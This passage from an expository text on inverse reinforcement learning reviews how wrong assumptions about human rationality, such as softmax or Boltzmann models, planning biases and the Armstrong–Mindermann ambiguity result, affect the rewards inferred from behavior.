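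### Experiments with wrong models

Hong and colleagues tested their more optimistic result in three gridworlds where moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer inferred only the reward at a goal, from the behavior of an agent that could instead take a nearer reward of 1. The simulated agents either underestimated how often their moves would go wrong or discounted the future too heavily, while the observer assumed a soft-optimal agent without these biases. In all three gridworlds, small differences between the assumed and actual policies led to small errors in the inferred reward.

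Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The quantity to infer was the pad's horizontal position. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled demonstrations, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to produce the assumed behavior models. The inferred position became more accurate as the imitation policy's share of the mixture increased. This is encouraging, but the most accurate model was trained on the same demonstrations it was used to explain. When researchers instead build a model from psychological theory, the inferred reward may not improve as steadily as the model gets closer to human behavior.

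Inference suffered more in Chan and colleagues' simulations with biased demonstrators. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10, instead of using the correct model of the bias, impaired inference far more than the differences between the biases did. In one gridworld, a shortsighted agent heads for the only reward within its planning horizon. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, this path makes sense only if the reward the agent ignored is not much better, so an observer using that model underestimates the more distant reward. The same behavior can be informative to an observer who knows the agent is shortsighted.

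### Do people choose as the softmax predicts?

With two options and a positive β, a softmax gives the better option a probability above one half. People systematically violate this prediction on some questions. Horter and colleagues describe the Linda problem, in which participants read about an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller. If the reward is for a correct answer, no positive β can explain a majority choosing the wrong one. Horter and colleagues simulated the biased answers in their training experiments, so those experiments do not measure how often people give such answers.

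Irrelevant information can also affect choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a single correction for all goods would not remove it. They also cite work in which noisy rationality explained human behavior on several datasets better than alternatives. The softmax can thus be a good approximation on average and still be wrong in predictable ways.

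Evidence from sequential tasks is similarly mixed. The softmax over Q* and the trajectory-level law nearly tie in the taxi data, which is only weak evidence about which one drivers follow. Orsini and colleagues (2021), cited by Skalse and Abate, found detectable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from standard behavioral models.

Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used IRL to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%. This shows that inferred rewards can be useful at scale, but it does not test the softmax assumption, because such a flexible reward can compensate for many errors in the behavior model.

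The softmax also makes a doubtful prediction about duplicate options. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the softmax gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the buses' total share rises from 50% to 67%. In general, duplicating an option with probability p raises its total share to 2p/(1 + p). A commuter who doesn't care about color would presumably still take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. An observer who assumes the softmax with λ = 1 would then infer that each bus is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69 less than the car, although the commuter values them equally.

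In the economists' version of the model, the error comes from giving each bus an independent private bonus. Anything that makes a commuter favor the red bus on a particular morning, such as wanting to read, also makes them favor the blue one. Economists therefore often use models in which similar options share part of their bonus.

For an MCE agent, the problem extends to whole plans. In the earlier example with three equally good routes, the model gives each route a probability of 1/3. If the two routes that share a first stretch differed only in which side of a traffic island they passed, the Boltzmann-rational probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 would be more plausible. If they led through different neighborhoods, equal probabilities could be reasonable. The inferred reward therefore depends on which options the analyst counts as different.

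### Inferring the planner and the reward together

An observer might try to learn the behavior model from the same behavior as the reward, instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns rewards into behavior a planner, p, and write the observed policy as π = p(R), where R is the reward. They prove that every reward is compatible with every policy, because a planner that returns π for every input satisfies π = p(R) for any R.

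They assume that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly, so more data from the same situations would not help. They also state that observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity. Whatever policy the observer chooses, some compatible reward makes that policy's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

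- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for the others
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

These pairs are simple because a short program can construct each of them from π, and any compatible pair contains enough information to compute π. A realistic account of a person must also specify which behaviors are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the account more complex, but their argument is qualitative, and the comparison depends on the programming language. It is easier to show that the sign of the reward is ambiguous. A person who pursues R with planner p behaves identically to one who pursues −R with a planner that negates its input and then applies p, and the second description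 is only slightly longer.

The standard models rule out these solutions by assumption. For example, requiring β to be positive excludes an agent that tries to minimize its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior and do not follow from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest that people share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

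Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with only a few such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This does not resolve the sign ambiguity, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

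Their planner was a neural network that takes an environment and a reward as input and returns a policy. When some rewards were known, they first trained the network on those tasks, then held it fixed and adjusted the reward in each remaining task until the predicted policy matched the observed one. Without known rewards, they learned the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner close to optimal. The simulated demonstrators moved through gridworlds and had biases such as shortsightedness, overconfidence and hyperbolic discounting.

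Learning the planner sometimes led to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, even when some rewards were known. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend combining flexible learning with known facts about human biases. A more accurate neural planner would reduce the approximation errors, but the observer would still need known rewards or an assumption of near-optimality.
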